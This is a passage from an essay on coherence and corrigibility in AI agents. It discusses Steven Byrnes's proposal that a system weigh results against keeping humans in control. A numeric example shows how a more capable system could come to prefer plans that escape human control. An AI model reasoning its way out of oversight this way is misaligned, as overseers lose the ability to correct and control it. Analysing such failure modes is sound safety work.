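But pressure toward coherence need not make an agent purely forward-looking. The promise-keeper has nothing to reform, because it gets what it wants by keeping its word. The status-quo keeper may miss a pair of swaps that would together leave it better off, which gives it a reason to plan ahead but not necessarily to rank all its options. The sunk-cost honorer should want to stop honoring sunk costs if it finishes projects because it confuses past spending with future gains. If it instead cares about waste, reform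 might only make it more systematic, so that it also counted the extra money it would waste by going on.

An agent might also change more than its own standards require. An agent that finds a conflict between keeping a promise and making a profit could settle it by caring less about promises. Grace's argument gives the agent a reason to settle the conflict, but doesn't establish how the agent will settle it.

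### Caring about results and other things

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a capable system must care about future states to some extent, because otherwise it wouldn't find ways around obstacles. But he argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that it could care about other things at the same time, as people constantly do. For example, someone can be good at business and work hard to build a successful company while refusing to lie to her investors.

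Byrnes suggests a system that judges a plan partly by its results and partly by whether it fits an idea such as "the humans remain in control". One worry is that a clever enough system would remove the second criterion to get better results. Byrnes replies that the system would judge this plan like any other, and that the plan would score very badly on keeping humans in control.

The reply works only if the second concern has enough weight. Suppose a plan that escapes human control would achieve 100 units of good results and one that respects it would achieve 80. If the system subtracts 30 for the loss of human control, it chooses the second plan, 80 to 70. If it later finds a way to achieve 150 by escaping control, it chooses that instead, 120 to 80. A more capable system will find more plans of this kind, so a weight that was high enough when developers tested it may later be too low. Developers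 could make the penalty larger than any possible gain, but then the system would refuse every plan with even a slight risk of losing human control, and almost every plan carries some.
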